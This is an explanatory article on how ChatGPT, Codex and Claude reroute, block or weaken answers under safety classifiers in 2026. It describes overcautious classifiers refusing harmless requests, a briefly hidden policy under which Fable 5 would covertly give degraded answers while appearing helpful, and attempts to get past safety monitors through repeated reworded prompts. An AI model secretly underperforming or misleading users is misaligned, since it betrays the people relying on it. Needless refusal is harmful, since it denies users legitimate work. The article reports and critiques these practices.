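In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield described paying users who wanted to keep the model they had selected but could not turn off the routing. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house, but accepted that OpenAI has a responsibility to users who might be vulnerable.

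The lack of an off switch is the easier part to defend. Someone who believes that only GPT-4o understands them has a strong reason to turn the routing off, and may be the person it is meant to protect. Leaving a suicidal user with a model that agrees too readily could also contribute to a death, which is far worse than annoying an adult by sending a harmless request to GPT-5. That difference justifies a sensitive classifier, even if it produces many false positives.

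It doesn't justify hiding the switch. OpenAI could have labelled the rerouted answers, as Claude's app does after a fallback, and still refused to let users opt out. A prominent notice about the switch might make a person in crisis feel watched or rejected. Lex objected that by citing acute distress, OpenAI implied that everyone it rerouted might be in crisis. A plain label would have avoided both problems, because it names the model without giving a reason for the switch.

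The more often a router catches harmless messages, the better the replacement model has to be at ordinary work, because that is most of what it will receive. The October update helped because GPT-5 Instant was already most people's everyday model.

### Emotional conversations in 2026

GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 removed the switch that had caused most of the anger. OpenAI's October help page still had a sentence on safety switching, but it didn't specify what triggers a switch, which model takes over or how users are notified. Plus and Pro users now get quick answers and longer reasoning from the same model, so a safety switch on those plans might mean only more reasoning, though OpenAI has not explained this.

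Meanwhile, OpenAI put more of its effort into making the default model cautious at the right moments. One example is the safety summaries of May 2026, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI tested them with GPT-5.5 Instant on cases where the risk became clear only across several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about the user.

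Default models do not always improve in this respect. In August 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad answers. On self-harm, 90.1% of its replies followed the rules, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no such decline in experiments with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The risk that a new default model will do worse is still a reason to keep a separate route for the most serious conversations.

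### Age prediction as an account-level trigger

OpenAI first set out its plan for estimating users' ages in *Building towards age prediction* (16 September 2025). In an accompanying essay, Altman wrote that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. If it was unsure of a person's age, it would "play it safe" and treat them as under 18. Altman accepted that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy but thought the trade-off worthwhile.

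By December 2025, OpenAI was in the early stages of introducing its age prediction system, and it began the general rollout on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system's inputs include a user's stated age and how they use ChatGPT over time.

Most of the clues are indirect and can be inconclusive. If the system is not confident or has incomplete information, it applies the under-18 rules. This probably affects new accounts most, since they have little history for the model to examine. Age prediction is also harder for adults to avoid than the emotional router, because they can reword a message that sounded distressed, while an age estimate applies to every conversation on the account.

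### How an adult corrects the estimate

An adult can check the account's age category under Settings > Account > Age and select "Verify age" to start correcting it. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, then asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. In Italy, it may require both. If the person submits a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie.

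Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account and removes the teen protections, though the removal can take a short time. People who prefer not to submit a selfie or document can keep using ChatGPT under the teen rules.

In January 2026 OpenAI promised that adults placed in the under-18 group by mistake would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But under OpenAI's November instructions, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated estimate moves them out of the adult version, while for others the option's availability varies by account. A temporary fault in the phone apps was also showing the "Verify age" option to people who could not use it.

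Some adults were placed in the wrong age group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described users who objected to giving up personal information to correct a mistake they hadn't made. The article does not show how common the problem was, and OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

The only public error rate is for the opposite mistake, classifying minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system did this about 12% of the time. OpenAI could lower the figure by requiring stronger evidence before treating a user as an adult, but more adults would then have to prove their age.

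The same figure alarmed people inside OpenAI for another reason. The company was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, and age prediction was meant to keep minors out. It was also meant to give more freedom to adults, whom OpenAI said it wanted to "treat like adults" once it could tell them apart from teenagers. As of August 2026, adults had accepted the age checks, but OpenAI was still blocking graphic erotic content for everyone.

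### The same model under stricter rules

OpenAI's documentation indicates that an age estimate changes the rules and some features but not the model. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an OpenAI help page from December 2026, describes the teen version as "the same capable ChatGPT" with added protections. The August safety report supports this, because the two models OpenAI tested against its standards for teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, are the same two it gives adults.

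The stricter behaviour comes partly from extra safety data that OpenAI uses to train the models to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers and not to present themselves to them as a substitute for real relationships. Separate protections in the app limit sensitive content and encourage breaks. On difficult test conversations about eating disorders, the share of acceptable answers rose from 63.5% with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 80.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI called the models broadly comparable and reported no statistically significant differences, so the rise may be partly chance.

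An adult wrongly placed in the teen group could still notice a change in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the current teen version, launched on 18 August, added reminders that appear when a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework. They direct the user to Study Mode, which offers hints and questions before a solution. A 30-year-old on an evening course who wants a worked answer might reasonably call this a downgrade, although the model could have solved the problem. OpenAI also reserves some products for people aged 18 and over, including "dots", its agents that keep working between conversations, but it shows no advertisements to accounts in the teen group.

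The August version set stricter rules on emotional matters. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lex's user had treated the assistant as someone with opinions of its own, and an adult who did the same after being mistaken for a teenager would meet these rules in every conversation. To the user, this could look much like the emotional router, even though no second model is involved.

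TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cautioned that the new tools do not give families complete oversight or guarantee an appropriate answer every time. The system can also remove a teenager's protections by mistake. In late 2026 OpenAI was gradually introducing automatic moves to the adult version, which it describes in *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. It notifies the user and any linked parent about a week beforehand. A teenager wrongly judged to be an adult can stop the change by verifying their age, but a parent cannot do it for them.

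## Restricted subjects and hidden weakening, February to June 2026

OpenAI built the emotional router and the age system to protect the person using ChatGPT. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their strongest models to stop users from harming other people, for example by breaking into computer systems. On certain subjects, both companies replaced the selected model with an older one. On one subject, building advanced language models, Anthropic briefly chose instead to make the selected model's answers worse without telling the user.

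### Cybersecurity requests in Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and tests software. It comes with paid ChatGPT plans. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced a new model for it on 5 February. OpenAI treated this model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find serious software weaknesses by itself. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and described its safeguards as a precaution.

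As one safeguard, OpenAI might route a request from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model, if its systems detected an elevated cybersecurity risk. How much capability a developer lost depended on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, OpenAI reported almost equal scores for the two models (56.8% and 55.6%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests the command-line skills a coding agent needs, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.2%.

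OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described a two-tier check like the one for GPT-5.6, with a fast classifier followed by a safety reasoner. OpenAI allowed low-risk work, such as educational exercises, even if an attacker could conceivably misuse it. It limited access to high-risk "dual-use" work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders and includes large-scale scanning for weaknesses. It prohibited harmful acts such as stealing passwords from other people's systems.

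OpenAI could flag a single request or a whole account. The launch announcement mentioned only requests, but the system card explained that OpenAI also kept a running assessment of each account, with strikes and expert reviews. People who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarised OpenAI's documentation as of April, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account after repeated flags, including requests that had nothing to do with security. The rerouting lasted until the user resolved the flags through verification or the restriction ended.

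### Developers flagged by mistake

OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards might affect developers doing legitimate security work while it adjusted the classifiers, but the mistakes also affected developers doing other work. Vaughan collected complaints that developers had posted on Codex's public issue tracker. One came from a developer who was redesigning a user interface in a codebase they were authorised to work on, and none of whose prompts concerned security. Another developer was speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was building a program that used their own browser cookies.

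The safety reasoner's test results make such complaints easy to believe. For this monitor, OpenAI published precision, the share of flagged items that are risky, as well as recall, the share of risky items that are flagged. For user prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision was 37.1%, so about 63 of every 100 flagged prompts were false positives. For the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%, so about 76 of every 100 flagged responses were false positives.

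OpenAI built the test from hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so these percentages don't apply directly to everyday use. Ordinary coding requests should be easier to clear, which would raise precision, but real attacks are much rarer in everyday use than in a test set, which would lower it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted more false positives to miss fewer dangerous requests.

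The monitor also examined the agent's outputs and its tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open files or run programs. A developer redesigning a settings page might never mention security, but the agent might open a nearby file that handles passwords. That would be a context-level trigger, which rewording the request might not remove. Vaughan's examples don't establish that this happened, and a software fault, rather than the classifier's normal errors, may have caused some of the February flags.

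### What Codex users were told

At first, OpenAI did not tell users about the switch. On 12 February, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different that afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had written the reply. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a message in which OpenAI said it planned to add notifications of the rerouting to every version of Codex.

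OpenAI had said in its launch announcement a week earlier that it might reroute requests, but a developer whose program stopped working that afternoon had no reason to connect the two. The technical log identified the model correctly, so anyone who knew where to look could prove the switch. By April, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request.

Users who wanted GPT-5.3-Codex back could report a mistake with a feedback command or join the programme that OpenAI described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals joined by verifying their identity on the ChatGPT website so, like adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers, they had to provide personal information to correct the company's error. The Hacker News subscriber reported that the rerouting returned even after verification. OpenAI had warned in its system card that it would continue to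 monitor verified users and could withdraw their access, though the card did not explain this case.

OpenAI had different rules for companies that used its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The forum thread quotes a notice that OpenAI might temporarily withdraw access to GPT-5.3-Codex after suspicious activity and return an error. This could interrupt a business's work, but the business would know that the selected model hadn't answered.

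OpenAI had removed both models from Codex subscriptions by early June, as users discussed in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. For the GPT-5.6 models that followed, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a visible delay. Codex now tells the user that a request needs additional safety checks, and may offer to retry it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. If the user does nothing, the selected model continues once the request passes the checks. OpenAI says Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

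### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and included it in its paid subscription plans. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer in place of Fable 5, and it promised to inform users every time this happened.

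Cybersecurity was restricted because models of this class are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The restriction on biology and chemistry was broader and covered most requests on those subjects. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though it had not been trained for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. The last restricted subject was distillation, which means training a competing model on an existing model's answers.

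Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so someone with 20 typical sessions a week could expect at most about one fallback. But the rate varied widely between users. A biochemist might see a fallback in almost every session, because most biochemistry questions belonged to a restricted subject, while a novelist might never see one.

Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade. The same question soon received a normal answer. Anthropic has since loosened some of the restrictions. It revised the biology safeguards in August, and Fable 5.1, released in September, permits some searching for software vulnerabilities.

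### The exception on page 13

Anthropic left a fourth subject out of the launch announcement but included it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page safety document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company had introduced measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where frontier LLMs are the most advanced large language models. Its examples were systems for a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, software that spreads training across many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips.

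Anthropic wrote that on this subject the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Fable 5 would still answer, and the label beside the answer would be accurate, but Anthropic would have made the answer less useful. This is a rare case of a provider describing its own hidden weakening in writing.

Anthropic named three methods. With prompt modification, the service rewrites the user's request or adds to it before it reaches the model. For example, the service could add an instruction to give only general advice, while the user still saw the original request. A steering vector is a set of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They could use one to make the model less thorough on a subject without retraining it or changing the prompt. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning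 trains only a small part of a model or a small addition to it. A provider could train an addition that makes the model worse at chip design and activate it only for flagged requests.

The company gave these methods as examples and didn't specify which ones it used or how much worse the answers became. Fine-tuning also makes it harder to distinguish weakening a model from replacing it, because a model with retrained parts is arguably a slightly different model. With any of these methods, the user would see the name Fable 5 and no notice.

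Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If traffic means requests, that is 300 in every million, but the share could be much larger for the organisations concerned. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, and all the weakened requests came from them, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of what they sent. AI developers probably send far more requests than average, which would reduce the share. If they sent ten times as many, it would be 3%. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the weakened requests would have come from people who were not building a frontier model.

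The end of the paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz also quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was meant to reassure readers. Anthropic expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond its effectiveness at developing frontier models, and added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests". This was hardly reassuring for people developing such models, since they are more likely to trust and use an answer that looks helpful.

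The exception also made the launch announcement misleading. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback, which made up more than 95% of the total. Sessions with hidden weakening also had no fallback, so the claim covered them. Unless Anthropic weakened Mythos 5 in the same way, the claim was wrong for the few users affected.

### Errors in the press accounts

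Fable 5 weakened its own responses on this subject. Anthropic had ruled out switching to another model, and critics learned of the policy from the model's documentation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic had not disclosed this in the documentation. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described the weakening correctly and contrasted it with the visible redirection of biology and cybersecurity requests.

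The mistake matters because a user can look for a silent switch in a log, as the Codex subscriber did, but a log would not have helped here because it would have correctly named Fable 5. Engadget also wrote that researchers "found" the behaviour, which suggests that they had caught Fable 5 giving weakened answers. Willison and Goldman both traced the protest to the paragraph in the system card, and neither reported a specific answer that Anthropic was known to have weakened. Anthropic's system card is very good evidence that the policy existed, but evidence of its effect on actual work is missing.

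### The objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available AI models, made the most detailed case against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to impose the visible filters, and consistent in doing so, even if they could be frustrating. But Lambert objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user, calling it "categorically misaligned AI". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, and Fable 5 would have been doing what Anthropic intended. Lambert used the word from the user's perspective, to describe a system that pretends to help while working against the person relying on it.

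Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology. The different treatment was hard to explain if safety was the reason in both cases, and Lambert concluded that the hidden measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a company could also hide a safeguard because it was in a hurry, which is the explanation Anthropic later gave. But Anthropic had invited the suspicion by hiding the measure on the one subject where its safety concerns and commercial interests most obviously coincided.

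Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told followers that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His concern for the wider safety debate applies whatever Anthropic's real motive was. If a company cites safety to justify a hidden measure that also hurts its competitors, people will be less willing to believe the next safety argument, even a sound one about biological weapons.

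Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. A notice on the screen would not answer this objection. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, warned that researchers applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find the model "becoming a bit dumb" at the AI part of the work. Anthropic's examples were narrower, although a medical laboratory training its own very large model might well have needed the kind of help they covered.

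According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that the restrictions would interfere with academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research. Suppose a university group wants to measure how well Fable 5 can plan the training of a large model, perhaps to judge whether AI is close to improving itself. Under the hidden policy, the group might record a low score and conclude that the model lacked the skill. With a visible fallback, it would at least know that Opus 4.8 had answered.

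### Whether hiding a safeguard makes it more precise

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it restricted this work because it did not want to help other AI developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

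Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the restriction until it abandoned the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement to developers. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

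The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed. Someone who wants help with a rival model can ask for a training system, see the notice, describe the project as a university exercise and try again. Each attempt reveals a little more about what triggers the classifier. To stop this, the company has to block the reworded requests too, which means also blocking some real university exercises. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell which wording worked, so the company can restrict a narrower range of requests.

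OpenAI's experience with Codex supports the claim about probing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took about 10 hours to find an attack that got many kinds of harmful requests past the safety reasoner. The institute succeeded on about 78% of the test set with up to 200 attempts at each request. Repeated attempts are most useful to an attacker who can tell immediately which ones failed.

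Anthropic's visible cybersecurity safeguards, by contrast, held up fairly well. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a safeguard on almost any request, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. A visible safeguard can therefore be strong. But Anthropic had spent months on its visible safeguards and had tuned them so cautiously that the separate one for biology and chemistry reacted to a question about protein, which fits the company's account of the trade-off.

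The defence is weak because it covers how many false positives occur but not how much harm each one does. When Anthropic flags a harmless question visibly, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, knows why it may be worse, and can reword the question or complain. Visible flagging was useful for the protein question, because an ordinary user could identify the mistake on the first day and Fable 5 soon answered normally. When Anthropic weakens an answer secretly, a user flagged by mistake may spend days on bad advice while paying Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for). That user can't report the error, so Anthropic loses one of the best ways of learning that its classifier needs correcting.

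Hiding the safeguard would also have worked less well against the organisations Anthropic worried about most. A large AI company can run the code Claude writes, measure whether a training system works and ask other models the same question. An independent researcher has fewer ways to check and is more likely to accept the weakened answer. Secrecy would still have slowed a large competitor and added to its costs, but it would probably have been most misleading to the people who posed the least risk.

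Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the policy at all, since outsiders would have struggled to discover it. But once competitors had read page 13, they knew to check Claude's work, and honest users knew that any disappointing answer about AI training might have been weakened deliberately. The policy affected only about 3 in 10,000 requests, but everyone working near the subject had a reason to doubt the answers they received.

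### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told Wired. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity, and users would see this every time. Developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal.

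Anthropic revised its system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. In the new version, the company described the same fallback arrangements for these requests as for the other restricted subjects, in its apps and in the API.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that with this change users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. This is consistent with the revised system card, where Anthropic wrote that it had put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first and would improve their precision after the launch. The card has no new estimate to replace the 0.03%, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many extra requests the visible version caught, which would have been the best test of Anthropic's argument for secrecy.

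At first, users had little chance to see the new notices. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and restored it later.

Lambert praised the quick reversal, which addressed a key concern, but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Mowshowitz called hiding the restriction a serious mistake but defended the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic had fully legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable 5.

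The reversal settled whether Anthropic would tell users, but not who may decide that a researcher can't use the best available model to study or build AI. Howard's objection applies to the visible fallback as much as to the hidden weakening. Concern about careless competitors and an interest in having fewer of them would both lead Anthropic to the same rule, so outsiders can't infer its motive from the rule alone. Anthropic's own assessment of the danger was also modest. In the same system card, it reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of its own progress. A model short of either level could still help a competitor considerably, but these findings make restricting other people's research less urgent than restricting cyberattacks.

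Offering exceptions for AI research would have been stronger evidence that Anthropic's motive was safety. The company planned trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, which would let vetted specialists use the model with the relevant safeguards removed. It described no such programme for AI research in the launch announcement, so a university group with careful safety practices faced the same restriction as a competitor with none.

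## Memory, connected data and account history as triggers, June to December 2026

Anthropic could switch people away from Fable 5 even if they had not asked about a restricted subject, because its safety checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. Anthropic applies the same rule to Claude Opus 5 and the later Opus 5.5.

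### What the checks read and what happens next

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the launch of Opus 5, describes the model's cybersecurity check. A probe (a small detector) examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the request and the answer. The internal activity depends on all the text in the context, so a stored line about a job in computer security could trigger the probe when the user asks for a wedding speech. The second model should catch some of these mistakes, since it also evaluates the answer, which is only a speech.

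The effect of such a line also depends on which model the user has selected. In autumn 2026, Anthropic handled flagged requests in Claude's apps as follows.

| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Restricted biology | Frontier AI development | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers | An Opus model may answer |
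| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. A memory such as "works in virology" could therefore cause a biology fallback for someone using Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but not for someone using Opus 5. Someone who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might start to see fallbacks without changing anything else.

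After the usual notice and label appear, the model menu stays on the weaker model. Anthropic advises editing the previous message to avoid another fallback, which helps if that message was the cause. But editing it doesn't remove a memory that triggered the fallback, and a new conversation may load that memory again.

Turning off "Switch models when a message is flagged" in the settings has the same weakness. The conversation then pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model, but neither option removes a memory or disconnects a service. The user would have to work out that a memory or connected service was responsible, and Anthropic describes the notice as explaining that the model switched, not which text caused it.

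A mistaken block can also cost money. When a classifier stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request if the subject is biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not if it is cybersecurity. It charges separately for the Opus answer, with a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into a second model. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the subjects with the fewest false positives.

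Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to send a classifier hundreds of reworded requests. But suppose a programmer pays by the token and starts each session with 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and tool descriptions. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, so a biology block at the start of a session would cost the programmer about 50 cents before any answer arrived. If a connected file caused the block, the programmer could pay this again in every new session.

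### A fallback after "hello!"

The best-known case that may have involved a context-level trigger began on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed bug report 66657 on the public issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. He wrote that Opus 4.8 was replacing Fable 5 on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account". In one of those sessions he had typed only "hello!".

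Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quoted the report for The Register, a technology news site. According to Famulare, the classifier reacted before Claude had opened any files, used any tools or read any of his code. This rules out the most obvious causes in the context, such as a research paper in the project folder.

Claude Code sends the model a preamble with every request, even a greeting. The preamble contains Claude Code's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the names of any connected servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way of connecting AI systems to outside data and software. hyrax.dev's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code review, reported that the classifier had reacted to a bare "hello" in six consecutive sessions. Famulare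 concluded that the classifier was reacting to the preamble. One of his servers was named "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections".

That name refers to worldwide statistics on illness and death, which are of little use to someone making a weapon. But a classifier screening for biology could easily flag the word "disease". If Famulare was right, the tools he had connected for his job were causing a fallback before he asked for anything.

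### Whether the tool names were the cause

A test of Claude Code helps separate the effect of the tool names from that of the rest of the preamble. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, from seconds0.pages.dev, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, each in a separate run. It took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of academic test questions. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

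| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

None of the questions on mathematics and philosophy failed, as they should have if Claude Code's standard instructions were enough to trigger the classifier. Something particular to Famulare's set-up or account therefore probably caused his fallbacks, and the server names are an obvious candidate.

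The biology results also make his explanation more plausible. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how cells use energy from electrons. A classifier that reacted to these might well have reacted to the name of a disease database.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time, so the test and Famulare's sessions may have involved different versions. Blocked questions in the test also ended in an error message instead of an answer from Opus. This may be because the test used Claude Code 2.1.161, which is older than the minimum version mcp.directory lists for Fable 5, 2.1.170, and may not have handled fallbacks properly.

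Switches after other users' greetings are harder to explain. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes an earlier bug report, number 66587, in which a developer typed "hi", received a greeting from Fable 5 and was then moved to Opus 4.8. Several users reproduced the problem. They probably had not all connected disease databases, though other text in their contexts may have triggered a classifier. Fable 5 also replied before the switch, unlike in Famulare's account. There may have been two separate faults on launch day, or one general fault unrelated to server names.

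An account-level cause is also possible. Famulare described the problem as affecting his account, and account history would produce the same result in every session, just as tool names would. He could have tested his explanation by disconnecting the servers and typing "hello!" again. If Fable 5 then answered normally, and the fallback returned when he reconnected them, the servers would almost certainly be responsible. Giving the same servers neutral names would show whether the names alone mattered. Without such a test, his explanation is plausible and fits the evidence better than a fault in the standard preamble, but it is still an inference.

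### Whether the switch was silent

Famulare called the change a "silent switch to Opus 4.8", but Claburn, who quotes him, writes that users get a notification when the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation cause a fallback. Anthropic took the same position that week in a statement that Willison reproduced. It promised to make its hidden restriction on AI development visible in the same way as the safeguards for "cyber and bio".

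Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) provides some independent evidence of visible switching. It included a screenshot of the Claude app reverting to a less capable model after basic questions about cancer. But Famulare was using Claude Code, where the display could have been different or faulty on the first day.

hyrax.dev asserted that Claude Code gave no notification at all, and that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. The second part is wrong. Anthropic's reversal concerned the hidden weakening of answers about AI development, which involved no change of model. This makes hyrax.dev a poor witness on the first part, and it also had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of unnoticed changes. But its readers were not alone in their suspicion. Users of a Claude Code discussion group were asking in the same week why their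 sessions kept "silently" switching models, according to mcp.directory.

Famulare may have meant that the software switched models without asking him. Automatic switching was on by default, so a person who typed "hello!" could get a different model without choosing it, even if an on-screen notice announced the switch. He evidently knew about the switch, because he reported that it happened on the first turn and gave the event's technical name, "model_refusal_fallback". He could have learned this from a notice or a log.

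Some notices are also easy to miss. Claude Code can divide a task among several agents, and hyrax.dev quotes Anthropic guidance that when one agent hits a refusal, only that agent switches to Opus. The main session stays on Fable 5. A programmer who checks the model name in the main window would see Fable 5, even though Opus had done part of the work.

Anthropic's stated policy was to tell users when a switch happened. It is unclear whether Claude Code did this in Famulare's sessions, even though he used the word "silent".

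### The missing cases of memory

Anthropic says that memory can cause a fallback, but no published case seems to show a stored memory doing so. The closest examples are two bug reports that Claburn lists, which involve other kinds of text. One user could not get Fable 5 to edit a résumé for an "Application Security Architect". Another wanted help with management software for a laboratory that did no research. Both tasks were ordinary, but the job title or setting came from a restricted field. A memory of the user's occupation would put similar words into unrelated conversations.

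An agent can also generate the triggering text itself. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes a request for Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. Fable 5 opened several browsers, wrote a program to take screenshots of their windows and changed the page to simulate a key press. It then built a small server to collect measurements from the page. Partway through the task, it "hit some invisible guardrail" and Opus took over.

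Willison did not identify the trigger. The cybersecurity classifier is a reasonable guess, because code that controls someone's browser and sends information to a server resembles an attacker's tools. Rewording the original request might not have helped, since the user had asked only about a scrollbar. The switch did little harm here because Opus could read everything Fable 5 had done, and it soon found and tested the two-line fix.

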